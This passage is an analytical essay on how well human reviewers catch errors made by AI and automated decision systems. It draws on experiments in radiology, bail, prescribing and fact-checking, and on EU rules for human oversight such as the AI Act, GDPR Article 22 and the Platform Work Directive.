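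American regulators first proposed a similar rule in 2009. After strong opposition, they eventually required firms to disclose the partner's name but not to have the partner sign. In a laboratory experiment, *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* found that requiring either disclosure or a signature reduced misreporting. Yet CPA Practice Advisor's *Does Audit Partner Discloure Rule Enhance Financial Reporting?* (2019) reported research that raised doubts about whether the American rule had improved financial reporting. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* describes the earlier evidence from other countries as mixed.

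The British result is encouraging for proposals to have named people sign off on AI decisions, but it concerns engagement partners, who can ask for more documents, spend longer on a suspicious account and refuse to approve it. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no right to see the underlying data would be signing without those powers.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, here the reviewer, takes the blame, and this protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

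One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. She points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then gave them control suddenly in a confusing emergency.

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined a patient dying by suicide after a doctor trusted an AI, and concluded that "it's still going to be the doctor" who takes the blame. Another asked who would be at fault when the AI was wrong.

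Expecting to be blamed doesn't show that the blame would be unfair. The psychiatrist was describing a doctor who could have assessed the patient herself but "sits back" and lets the machine decide. Elish's argument applies to people who could not realistically have prevented the harm.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read about cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, even if it was the machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less, so a human mistake can draw attention away from a machine's.

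The brain bleed lawsuits partly support the same idea. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was only about six percentage points lower than when there was no AI. But the share fell to about a third when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, so better information can shift some of the blame. The radiologist had full control in every version, and jurors could not blame the AI's maker or the hospital.

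A direct test would vary the reviewer's control and keep the harm the same. Some jurors could read about a radiologist who had ten minutes and the power to override the AI, and others about a radiographer who had 20 seconds and could only flag a case. Both groups would divide the damages between the reviewer, the hospital and the AI's maker. If Elish is right, the radiographer would still pay a large share.

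Punishing people who have little control is unfair, and it is also a poor way to catch errors. Suppose a radiographer loses $100 whenever a wrong reading reaches a patient, whether or not he flagged it. If the senior doctor acts on 90% of his correct flags, finding and flagging an error saves him $90 on average. If she acts on only 10%, it saves him $10, and he is still punished for nine out of ten errors he reports.

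The hospital could fix this by ending his liability as soon as he flags a reading, but that would give him a reason to flag most readings. Suppose letting an error through without a flag is still 100 times as bad for him as the time and effort of flagging. He then protects himself by flagging any reading with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. With the same ability as the invented reviewer (a d′ of 1.53) and 50 wrong readings in 1,000, he would flag 97% of the wrong readings and 62% of the correct ones, about 640 in total. If the senior doctor still acted on 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the mistaken ones, patients would get about 125 wrong readings, compared with 50 if nobody had checked the AI.

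## Rules on how reviewers use their authority

Two radiologists can have the same power to override an AI and still catch different numbers of errors, because their hospitals have different rules for using it. One hospital might show the radiologist the AI's reading as soon as she opens the scan, while another might hide it until she has entered her own. A hospital might also require her to write a reason for every override, call someone first, or keep her figure within a set range of the AI's. Rules like these leave the final decision with her, but they can change how well she spots errors or how sure she must be before overriding the AI.

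### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Recording her own judgment first should protect her from this. It also makes mock jurors more lenient toward her if she misses something.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters if reviewers make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

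When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who had seen its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had first made their own judgment. The AI marked a finding as present whenever its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist would report the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the AI's answers first and by 11 points in the other group. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder for those themselves.

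However, the radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and revised about 5% of those that contradicted the AI. They rated it useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, although a gap that large could be due to chance with so few people. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first didn't take noticeably longer.

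The effect on errors is clearest for findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the right answers are most reliable there. Radiologists who judged first had a catch rate of 66% and a false override rate of 6%, compared with 62% and 4% for those who saw the AI first. These figures give a d′ of about 2.0 and 2.1, so the two groups were about equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but those who judged first were more willing to contradict the AI.

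That may not be an improvement. The AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. At that error rate, judging first would correct about two more wrong outputs per 1,000 but wrongly change about 19 more correct ones. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that either order is more accurate. The radiologists also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

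Other experts have moved much further towards an AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' independent estimates with the ones they gave after seeing AI advice. On a scale where 0 means keeping their own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, they averaged 0.51, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible, since the average of two equally accurate estimates is usually more accurate than either one. It may be easier to shift an estimate by a few points than to change a diagnosis from absent to present, because changing the diagnosis means admitting that the first answer was wrong.

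### Calling in a second person

If people rarely abandon a judgment they have already made, someone else could settle their disagreements with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure for this called the hybrid confirmation tree. It works for questions with two possible answers:

1. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
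3. If they disagree, a second person answers without AI advice, and that answer is final.

The result is a majority vote in which the third voter takes part only when needed. The AI loses only if both people disagree with it. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If their mistakes are independent, the procedure's accuracy is:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

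The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person agrees with the first. The third term covers cases where the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the second person agrees with the AI. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The procedure is then right 82.6% of the time and needs a second person in 38% of cases.

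Now suppose one person answers first, then sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the data that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, on average, 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the person in the example would be right about 75% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

The formula also shows when the second person is worth having. The procedure beats the AI alone only if:

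[h / (1 − h)]² > a / (1 − a)

People who are right 70% of the time can therefore improve on an AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. People would need to be right more than about 81% of the time without help to improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, like the one in the invented example.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. They paired people who had answered without AI and worked out what the procedure would have decided. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice. It did worse in three, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of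 the time.

Most of the gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people changed their minds. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often seem to mislead people too, so their mistakes aren't independent, and people probably need to be more accurate than the formula suggests.

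So this procedure improves overall accuracy but catches fewer of the AI's errors. That is worthwhile if all mistakes do equal harm, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that uses human review mainly to stop rare but dangerous AI errors might prefer the advised reviewer.

The procedure also takes more labour, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison partly reflects this extra labour, because it set a single advised person against up to two people. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best people as tiebreakers. When the first person was among the weakest third, pairing them with one of the strongest third raised accuracy by 17 percentage points over giving the weaker person AI advice. But nobody in these calculations knew they were settling a dispute. A senior doctor who does know might look harder or suspect that the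 case is a trick.

### Showing several answers or only the evidence

If a second person is too expensive, a company can change what the reviewer sees. For example, if the AI offers two possible answers, she has to choose between them instead of approving one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with 46 people recruited online. The participants answered questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, the kind that selective automation would leave to people. For each question, they saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

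Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but the suggestions didn't clearly make people less accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its two answers were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people could answer these questions correctly on their own, so wrong suggestions had little room to lower accuracy. When the AI was right, its suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Seeing the two answers therefore helped people recognise a correct suggestion but did little to help them reject a wrong one.

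Leaving out the AI's answer may work better. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. A second AI helped by searching the web, and different groups saw different parts of its work. On sentences where the second AI had low confidence, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone.

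| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Seeing the assistant's verdicts helped people most when the assistant was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The quotations gave people something to check without giving them a conclusion.

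But the benefit disappeared as people got better at the task. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. The assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were alone. A company that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again after they have practiced.

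### Asking for written reasons

A rule can also require a reviewer to explain her decision in writing. Writing the explanation may make her notice that she doesn't have a good reason for the decision. It also takes time and leaves a record that others can criticise, so she may avoid decisions that require an explanation.

Suppose that missing an error and spoiling a correct output do equal harm, and that writing a reason costs the reviewer as much as a fraction k of that harm. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, she overrides when:

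p − (1 − p) > k

So p must be above (1 + k)/2. If k is 0.4, the rule raises her threshold from 50% to 70%. If she also has to write a reason when she agrees with the AI, she can't avoid writing one by agreeing, and the threshold goes back to 50%.

The best evidence on written reasons comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different combinations of three measures for 18 months. The practices' 248 clinicians were treating respiratory infections, such as colds and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

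The first measure suggested other treatments on the clinician's screen. The second prompted clinicians prescribing an antibiotic to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given. The third sent clinicians emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

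| Measure | Prescribing rate before | Prescribing rate at the end | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control practices) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Written reasons | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Written reasons had the largest effect, although prescribing also fell sharply in the control practices, which got none of the three measures. In a 2017 follow-up, the same researchers found that most of the difference from the control practices had disappeared a year after the prompts stopped. Practices with both written reasons and comparisons also had more return visits for possible bacterial infections than the control practices, which may be a sign of harm.

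*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, similarly found that measures that included accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. The review considers accountability and feedback together, so it can't show how much written reasons contribute.

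In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to give a reason only when they departed from the guidelines. This worked well because an antibiotic was nearly always the wrong choice for these diagnoses, so a rule that discouraged departures mostly prevented mistakes. A reviewer's overrides of an AI can either correct errors or introduce them. A higher threshold for overriding would help the hypothetical reviewer, whose overrides add more errors than they remove. But it would prevent some of the most useful overrides by a bail judge who makes good use of information the algorithm lacks.

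Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. That would make agreeing easier in the cases where a missed error could do the most harm. For those findings, the hospital could also require a radiologist who accepts the AI's reading to name what she saw on the image. Liu and Wu found that accuracy rose with a reminder to check the information when doctors and an AI disagreed, even though no written reason was required.

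Asking for a reason in every case would take a lot of time. If each reason takes two minutes, the hypothetical reviewer would spend about four hours explaining her 125 overrides, but over 33 hours explaining all 1,000 decisions. The hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she accepted the AI's output. This would remove only part of the incentive to agree, because most acceptances would still need no explanation.

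Requiring reviewers to give a reason for an override may have little effect if a very short reason is enough. Kentucky's bail judges needed only a couple of words to justify an override, and they still overrode most lenient recommendations. A hospital that lets radiologists choose "clinical judgment" from a menu would learn almost nothing from their reasons.

### Making an alert hard to override

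Hospital software often warns doctors about a prescription, for example when two drugs interact dangerously. Doctors can easily dismiss most of these alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts. The researchers judged that about 53% of the overrides they examined were appropriate.

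The share of appropriate overrides can be higher in other settings. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues judged 81.6% of overrides appropriate. But the inappropriate ones were more dangerous, leading to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 overridden alerts, compared with 2.7 for appropriate ones. Both studies are several years old and concern alerts based largely on fixed rules, so an AI that considers the whole patient record might produce very different figures.

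Making every alert harder to override may therefore do more harm than good. If a new obstacle stopped half of the appropriate overrides and half of the inappropriate ones in the intensive care study, it would block about 4.4 appropriate overrides for each inappropriate one. It would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping an inappropriate override were more than 4.4 times the harm of blocking an appropriate one.

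A hospital can instead reserve the obstacle for one especially dangerous drug combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals. The obstacle was an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. The hospitals randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to get either the new alert or the usual phone call from a pharmacist.

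The new alert blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered the same alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

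The obstacle also delayed or prevented treatment needed by four of the 52 patients involved in this group's alerts. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, but the university's review board stopped the trial after six months. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians, because it was so sure the alert would work.

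The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It included an instruction to contact the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but its only instruction for prescribing warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four patients were waiting for warfarin. The writer of such a rule has to predict the good reasons for breaking it, which is difficult before the rule has been in use.

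The trial's main measure also counts obedience, which can differ from good care. It would have counted a clinician who abandoned a necessary prescription as a success. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the trial can't show whether preventing the drug combination did more good than the delays did harm. They would have needed to know how many patients bled in each group.

A hospital that blocks overrides therefore needs a quick way for doctors to get an exception, and someone to check what happens to patients whose doctors give up trying to get one. A pharmacist who handles these requests by phone is effectively a second reviewer, and could improve decisions if he answers at once and knows the drugs well. If nobody answers at three in the morning, the doctor has to follow the alert.

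### Limiting how far a reviewer can change the output

When an AI's output is a number, such as a sales forecast or a recommended dose, a company can let a reviewer adjust it but limit the size of the change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether such limits would discourage people from using an algorithm at all.

Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could rely on a statistical model or on their own predictions, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use it. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

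In a second experiment, participants were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. When they couldn't adjust the predictions, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles, 71% by up to five, and 70% by up to ten. Participants who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, largely because more of them used the model.

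The experiments are less informative about reviewers who have to use an AI. For them, a limit on how far they can change its output mainly reduces both the harm and the good they can do. If a forecast is wrong by 40 percentiles, a reviewer who knows the right answer but can change it by only ten still leaves an error of 30. If the forecast is right and she mistakenly changes it, the limit keeps her error to ten. A tight limit therefore works well when the AI makes many small errors and the reviewer tends to overreact, but badly in a hospital where the software occasionally recommends ten times the right dose.

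A reviewer can't adjust a yes-or-no output by a few points, but an employer can limit the number of overrides. A limit of about 10 overrides per 1,000 outputs would suit the invented reviewer if she could use them on the outputs that looked most wrong. But she would have to decide on each case before seeing the later ones, so she might use up her overrides too early or save them for errors that never came.

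The limit would do the most damage if the AI suddenly got worse. If a software update raised the number of wrong outputs from 50 to 200, a reviewer limited to ten overrides would have to leave 190 in place, even if she recognised them all. The hospital could let her exceed the limit when a colleague agrees with her, which would still guard against mistaken overrides but allow her to deal with a serious failure.

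## What the law requires of a human reviewer

In the European Union, employers can't always decide for themselves what a reviewer may do, because three laws set minimum requirements. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that manage workers through an app.

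| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Yes, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Not in the article, but official guidance expects it | Yes |
| Competence and training | Yes | Guidance expects competence | Yes |
| Protection from punishment for overriding | No | No | Yes |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Applies | Four countries met the deadline for adopting it |

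### The power to override

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's site requires the provider to design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

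These articles assume that a reviewer should be able to override the AI, not just flag its errors. No published experiment seems to have tested this assumption directly. People in the Zurich card game worked much harder when they had the right to decide, which gives the law's approach some support. But the invented reviewer left 115 errors when she could override and 42 when she could only flag errors to a careful colleague. A hospital could probably still have her only flag errors if it made the colleague the official overseer, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff.

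There is better evidence that formal authority to override a system isn't enough. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system used in Poland from 2014 to 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help they would get. Employment advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

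Article 26 addresses several of these problems by requiring training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although the tennis umpires seem to have improved only on the slower shots. "Necessary support" might include enough time for each case, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

These requirements don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed that date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows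 that the amendment didn't change what Article 26 requires of reviewers.

### Warning reviewers about automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to help reviewers "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the AI. Awareness alone probably doesn't achieve much. Reminders to verify had little effect on Skitka's students, and even training about automation bias reduced only their commission errors. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. The evidence therefore supports the law's training requirement more strongly than its awareness requirement.

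The Act warns reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to accept recommendations too readily, but not about overriding recommendations they should follow. The bail judges and the online fact-checkers often did harm by making this second mistake. The warning might make reviewers override more often, which would help those who accept everything but not those who already override too much. A hospital could use test cases to show each radiologist how often she catches the AI's errors and how often she overrides it when it is right, so that she knows whether to override more or less.

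Tools that help reviewers interpret the output, which Article 14 gives as an example, can also make their decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A provider that added such explanations to satisfy the law could make its reviewers worse at rejecting errors.

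### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each of the two reviewers would confirm 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of true ones (0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both to confirm a match would therefore protect many innocent people but lose some correct identifications. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figures stay at 20% and 90%. The real result is likely in between, because the same face may mislead both reviewers.

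The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows the other's answer. Parallel checks prevent the first judgment from influencing the second. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that the Act requires something like parallel checks, but the article doesn't expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's answer. Experiments on people who share checking work have had mixed results, so a deployer can't assume that two checkers will each work as hard as one person checking alone.

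The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the second check where mistakes do the most harm.

### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must generally be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

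Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve everything the computer decides. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Case C‑634/21* (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data and her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so it made no difference that they were formally free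 to lend anyway.

The ruling also closed a gap in the applicant's right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have known enough to give one. A bank employee who reviews the refusal has the same difficulty, since she can't check a score if she doesn't know what went into it. The ruling didn't ban scoring outright. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

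The court looked at lenders' real authority, and the evidence suggests that regulators should do the same. But reviewers' agreement with a system doesn't by itself show that nobody is checking. An audit cited by the EDPS found that in 95% of cases Spanish police followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which might only mean that the system was usually right. The number of wrong scores a bank's staff catch in test applications would be better evidence that they really decide.

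The Dutch Data Protection Authority has published more detailed advice. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Dutch Data Protection Authority, 2025), draws on scientific literature and court decisions. In the final version, from July 2025, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The bail study partly supports this, since information beyond those inputs helped the better judges but not the weaker ones.

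### Protecting reviewers from punishment

A reviewer who has the power to override a decision may still fear how her manager will react if she uses it. Of the three laws, only the Platform Work Directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Union, 2024), addresses this in its oversight rules. Article 10 requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and it protects these people from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

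Fear of consequences probably affects reviewers. Bail judges followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, and mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI finding. But no published study seems to have tested whether legal protection makes reviewers override more often, or more accurately. Protection would probably make them more willing to override without making them better at recognising errors.

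Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without any threat, and protection from dismissal wouldn't change that. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

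A platform can also discourage careful review without punishing anyone for an override. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a computer to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issue debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. Article 10 requires "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight, which could make such targets harder to defend.

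Protecting reviewers from adverse treatment could also conflict with accountability, which reduced automation bias in some flight simulations. A platform needs to be able to tell a reviewer that she overrides too many correct decisions. The directive protects reviewers "where they exercise their functions", so courts may have to decide when criticism of poor work becomes adverse treatment.

Most EU countries haven't yet put these protections into national law, though the deadline was 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws, with about half of the other 24 countries debating them. Stawiska (2026) reported four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which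 Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Until a country adopts such a law, a reviewer there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

### Reducing review in stages

A pilot in Utah sets a timetable for relaxing review as evidence about the system builds up, which the European laws don't do. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in October without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

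The physician's authority changes at each stage. At first she can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage she can still find every error, but the patient may already be using the treatment. Once she sees only a sample, she can't correct most errors. The EDPS raises both objections to sampling and suggests checking more cases when the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

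A sample is more useful for measuring the AI's error rate than for correcting individual mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, four of them are wrong, and the physician checks 20 at random. She has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one error each week. Over ten weeks, that rises to about 99%, so she would almost certainly discover a lasting problem if she recognised the errors she saw. But she would see only about four of the 40 wrong prescriptions issued in that time.

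The first 100 patients can't show that errors are rare. An AI that was wrong for 3% of patients would still make no mistakes in 100 patients about 5% of the time. The early results also depend on how many errors the physician catches. If she catches only half, an AI that is wrong 4% of the time will seem wrong 2% of the time, and the state may relax its checks because she trusted the AI too much.

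Planted errors would help separate the AI's performance from the physician's. Airport security already uses this method, as the EDPS explains. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she found them. Nolla Health could add a few wrong prescriptions to the physician's queue in the first stage and remove any that she approved before they reached a patient. This would give an estimate of her catch rate, which could be used to correct the estimate of the AI's error rate.

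Reducing review makes sense if a person adds little to a very accurate AI, as the fact-checking experiments suggest. It is also more reasonable for acne creams than for drugs that can kill. But it relies on the early error rate lasting, so a major software update would be a good reason to return to the first stage.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer creates a false sense of security and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence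 that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification.

The EDPS shares many of these doubts and lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two are about technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three are about reviewers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role. The other seven are about how people and systems work together:

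- Automation doesn't influence people's judgment.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
- Reviewers have the authority to decide.
- Reviewers have suitable means of overriding the system.
- People and machines work better together.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The last assumption is closest to Green's concern. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers expected doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

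Article 14 of the AI Act aims human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements. As written, the Act does not treat oversight as a substitute for a good system, though providers may still use it as one.

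Green's claim that people can't provide effective oversight is too strong as a general rule. Some bail judges beat the algorithm, and the online fact-checkers did better than the AI on statements where its confidence was low. His claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt bad algorithms is plausible but harder to test, because researchers would need to compare what agencies adopted with and without such a rule.

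Others reply that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes protecting the dignity of those affected and having someone to hold accountable. If an app closes a courier's account, he may want to explain himself to a person who can reopen it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. The GDPR protects this interest through the rights to give one's point of view and contest a decision. Those rights mean little if the reviewer can't change the result, so the argument works only for reviewers who have that authority.

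Review can also be more accurate when it covers only the decisions people contest. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 loan applications and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others contest the decision, the invented reviewer sees 30 wrong refusals and about 48 correct ones. She usually catches 60% of wrong decisions and overrides 10% of correct ones, so she corrects 18 refusals and wrongly reverses about five. That leaves 37 errors, compared with 50 if nobody reviews the refusals and 115 if she reviews them all.

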